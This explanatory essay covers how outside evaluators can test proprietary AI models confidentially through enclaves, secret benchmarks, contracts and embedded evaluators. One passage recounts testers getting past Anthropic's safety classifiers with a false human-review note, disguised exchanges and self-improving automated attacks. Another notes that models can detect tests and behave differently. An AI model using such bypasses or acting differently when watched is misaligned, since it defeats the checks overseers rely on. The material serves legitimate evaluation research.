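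Testing a compressed model may not show how the full model behaves. The design lets a developer test the compressed model and sell the full one, with a signed record that the compressed model came from the full one. The full model, which ran on the GPU, did better on the multiple-choice questions, although the paper's text also gives a figure of 54.6 percent for it, which would make the difference smaller. In a chemistry test, a compressed model that knew less could look safer than the one on sale.

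A chatbot's behaviour also depends on its standing instructions, filters and the tools it can use. The developer would have to include all these in the attested software and repeat the audit whenever one changed. Repeating a test that both sides have approved should take little human effort, but developers would probably object to any rule that delayed an urgent fix.

Even if the deployed model is identical to the one tested, it can behave differently outside the test, because models can often detect when they are being tested. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, says it is very difficult for researchers to learn much beyond the settings they tested. Attestation can't help with this problem, though more realistic test material can.

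### Checking questions that outsiders can't read

If the institute's questions stay secret, outsiders can't spot a wrong answer in the key or a bias in how the institute chose the questions. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two hypothetical models that can each solve half of all possible tasks. If a test includes only tasks that the first model solves and the second fails, the first scores 100 percent and the second zero. The paper describes a similar problem in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, whose organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. A new model then has an advantage over those five. The chemistry institute could introduce this kind of bias by accident if it developed its questions on one company's model and kept those that drew dangerous answers. That company would then look worse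 than its rivals.

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content secret but publishing its design. The content includes the questions, the answer key and the rules for scoring answers. The design sets out what the test is supposed to measure, with evidence that the scores measure it.

The College Board, which runs the American university entrance exam known as the SAT, keeps the current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' university grades. Similarly, when the standards agency NIST tests face recognition software, it withholds the test images from vendors, often even after the test is over, but publishes detailed results.

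The chemistry institute could publish the topics its questions cover, the number of questions on each, and how often two graders agreed. It would find it harder to show that the scores predict real harm. The College Board can compare its test scores with the grades students earn a few years later, but it would be too dangerous to wait and see whether a chatbot's answers help someone make a weapon.

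Truong and colleagues are not quite consistent about scoring. They count the rule for matching answers to the answer key as secret content, yet list scoring criteria among the things to publish. In a safety test, outsiders would want to know whether an evasive answer counts as safe.

One argument for secrecy concerns incentives rather than leaks. In one economic model, an employer judges a worker on several measures and announces that it will choose at random between two ways of weighting them. The worker, who dislikes risk, responds by putting effort into all the measures. A developer that didn't know which hazards counted most would likewise have a reason to work on every one.

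Publishing a test's design wouldn't expose a wrong answer in the key, but a proposal by Wohnig and colleagues eventually would. Like Rajore and colleagues, they want the people who run a benchmark to commit to the questions in advance and reveal a random sample later. They would also retire a fixed share of the questions after every round. Researchers may study the retired questions, but nobody may use them for new scores. If the institute had 300 questions and replaced 60 each round, outsiders could read the whole original set after five rounds.

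If the institute publishes questions only after retiring them, the scores might already have influenced decisions about which models to release. The institute would also have to write 60 good questions every round and adjust the scores if the new ones were harder. Publishing retired questions suits mathematics better than weapons chemistry, where an old question may be as dangerous as a new one. The institute could instead show its retired questions to independent chemists under a confidentiality agreement. That should catch many errors, but each extra reader could leak the questions, and the public would have to trust the chemists.

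### What a list of questions misses

Testing every model on the same fixed list of questions makes the models easy to compare. But real attackers don't follow a fixed list, and when a request fails, they use what they learned from the failure to choose another wording.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what government testers found when they could work this way. They attacked the company's classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, and got text past an early version by adding a false note that a human had reviewed it. Another attack disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching the one weakness. The testers also built a system that started with a weak attack and improved it automatically until it worked on a wide range of requests.

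Anthropic attributes much of this to the testers' deep access. They had versions of the model with no protection, full protection and levels in between. They could see the classifiers' score for each attempt, so they knew when they were getting closer, and at critical times they were in touch with Anthropic's engineers every day. This is the company's own account of a voluntary project that had no comparison group of testers with less access. Still, it is plausible that someone who can see the classifier's score will find a weakness faster than someone who sees only a refusal.

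Other evaluators have looked at how models reason. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the nonprofit METR studied the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the working text a model writes before it answers. Trask and colleagues note that other tests need direct access to the weights, such as those that measure the exact probability a model gives each token.

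The double-blind pilots covered only the first row of the table below, so the rest of the last column is an estimate based on how those enclaves worked.

| Test | What the tester needs | Could it run in an enclave? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Answers or scores | Yes |
| Automated attacks | Many quick attempts, and ideally the classifier's scores | Yes, if both sides approve the attack program and a limit on attempts |
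| Human red-teaming (people trying to make the model misbehave) | A live conversation | Yes, but the developer can't fix a weakness it never hears about |
| Reading or changing internal signals | Code that runs next to the weights | Yes, if the results don't give away too much about the weights |
| Agents with tools | Other programs, often a network, and long runs | Only with simulated tools inside the enclave |
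| Investigating an incident | Logs, documents and staff to question | Mostly not |

Secrecy often isn't desirable in human red-teaming. Anthropic could repair its classifiers because the testers told it exactly how they had got past them. An institute that wants a developer to fix a weakness will usually hand over the attack, so it gains less from hiding its prompts than an institute that wants to reuse its questions next year.

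Agents are harder to test confidentially. In a typical test, the evaluator gives the model a task, such as breaking into a practice computer, and lets it run commands for hours. A double-blind enclave has to restrict outside connections because the questions or the weights could leak through any of them. The enclave would therefore have to contain the practice computer, every tool, and an imitation of any website the agent might try to visit. The imitation would be smaller and tidier than the real internet, which would probably make it easier for the model to detect that it was being tested.

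Even without an enclave, tests of agents are less reliable than tests of chatbots. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that each step from a model to a complete system and then to several agents adds sources of variation to the result.

### Reading the answers

Schnabl and colleagues' enclave releases only one overall score, so nobody reads what the model wrote. This was possible because they chose benchmarks that software can grade, but the software had trouble even with multiple-choice questions. It couldn't identify which option the compressed model had chosen in roughly one answer in ten, and it counted those answers as wrong. The model's accuracy was 51.4 percent with those answers included and 57.4 percent without them.

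A person who read a few answers would soon notice grading mistakes. If a program misgrades a tenth of the answers, a random sample of 30 will include at least one mistake 96 percent of the time. The two sides could agree in advance to release a sample of that size along with the score.

Large investigations produce more text than people can read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which in their view had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work often missed key details or was wrong or overconfident. He could tell because he could compare it with the transcripts. If an AI grader made the same mistakes inside an enclave that released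 only a total, nobody could make that comparison to find them.

Releasing every answer avoids this problem but gives away more of the developer's work. Someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train another model to imitate it, and Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't stop customers from copying a model through prompts. A chemistry test is probably too small to matter, since 300 answers of 200 tokens come to 60,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel. An automated attack program that made 100,000 attempts would produce 20 million tokens with answers of the same length. A developer might reasonably release all the answers from the chemistry test but only the successful attacks from the automated program.

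Those are also the answers most likely to be hazardous. If a model does explain how to make a nerve agent, an expert has to read the explanation to judge whether it would work. The institute can let the expert work on a computer with no network connection and delete the text afterwards, but it can't keep the text from the expert.

### Models too large for one machine

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask and colleagues write that frontier models are growing beyond trillions of parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, one trillion parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes, so a developer would need 13 such GPUs just to hold them. NVIDIA's protected mode connects at most eight. Newer GPUs have more memory, which helps for a while, but models are growing too.

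The technology is improving. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues wrote that protected GPUs could not yet work together. The next milestone for Trask and colleagues is a cluster of many machines with encrypted connections, along with software that would hide the model's architecture. This is possible in principle, though the engineering looks hard.

No system can yet run a double-blind test on the largest AI models at full size, so a developer that wants one has to compress its model or submit a smaller related model. Either choice makes the tested model differ more from the one customers get.

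### Contracts, visits and embedded evaluators

An evaluator can also reach a proprietary model without an enclave. The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Are the evaluator's questions safe? | What the evaluator sees of the developer's secrets | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-logging contract | Only if the developer keeps its promise | The model's answers | How the model responds |
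| Secure enclave | Yes, if the hardware is sound and someone has checked the code | Whatever results both sides agreed to release | How the model responds, and which model it was |
| On-site visit | Not if the test runs on the company's machines | Selected records and people, for a few days | What happened in a particular incident |
| Embedded evaluator | Not if the test runs on the company's machines | A great deal, under confidentiality terms | How the company trains, monitors and releases its models |

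A contract is the cheapest and quickest of these, and is probably enough for many tests. Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest that one accidental leak would barely change a score. An enclave is more useful when the questions are valuable enough that a developer might be tempted to train on them.

A visit can go much deeper than either, but the visitor may run out of time. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack initially had two days on OpenAI's premises, and the company invited it back twice.

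Embedded evaluators stay at a company longer than evaluators who only run a test. Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September 2026 to let outsiders work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can observe a model's training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to staff. They can then check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which no list of test questions can show, even if a secure enclave protects it.

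Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work on these terms. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything behind them, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

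Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about risks and incidents. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted content. Evaluators with less access have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, needs approval before it publishes.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that, depending on the project, they may see material including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its training).

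Several researchers think this falls well short of the pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also quotes Apollo's terms, which bar it from publishing what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may still tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

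OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Anthropic likewise says nobody has settled what embedded evaluators should see or who should pay for them.

Embedding evaluators at a developer protects the developer mainly through confidentiality agreements and redactions, and does little to keep the evaluators' questions secret. If METR's staff typed a secret question into a laptop that Anthropic had given them, Anthropic could presumably read it. An enclave would protect the question, but METR could not use it to learn how Anthropic makes decisions.

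The two arrangements could therefore work well together. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI had to trust Google about code it couldn't inspect. An embedded evaluator could read such code and vouch for it to an outside institute, which would then send its secret questions to the enclave. Every month, the same evaluator could also compare the hash of the tested weights with that of the files used to serve customers. This would be strong evidence that customers get the tested model, without the need to process all their requests in enclaves.

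The outside institute would have to trust the embedded evaluator instead of the developer, so it would want to know who pays that evaluator. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

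### When a developer declines

None of these arrangements works without the developer's consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes its agreements with the two government institutes as voluntary, and Anthropic also calls its own voluntary. In a document signed at the White House in September 2026, AI companies promised outside auditors or evaluators, but NPR reports that the document signalled no government regulation for now. Companies also usually choose their evaluators. Illinois will require large developers to commission yearly audits, but only from 2028.

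An enclave removes one respectable reason for a developer to refuse a test, which is that it would have to hand over its weights. The developer can still say that the code review would take too long or that the model isn't ready, and an outsider can rarely tell whether that is the real reason.

Refusals would be more informative if evaluators could discuss them publicly. METR can publicly question a redaction, and Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement. Before it starts negotiating, the chemistry institute could ask for a similar right to publish which companies it invited to take its test and how each replied.
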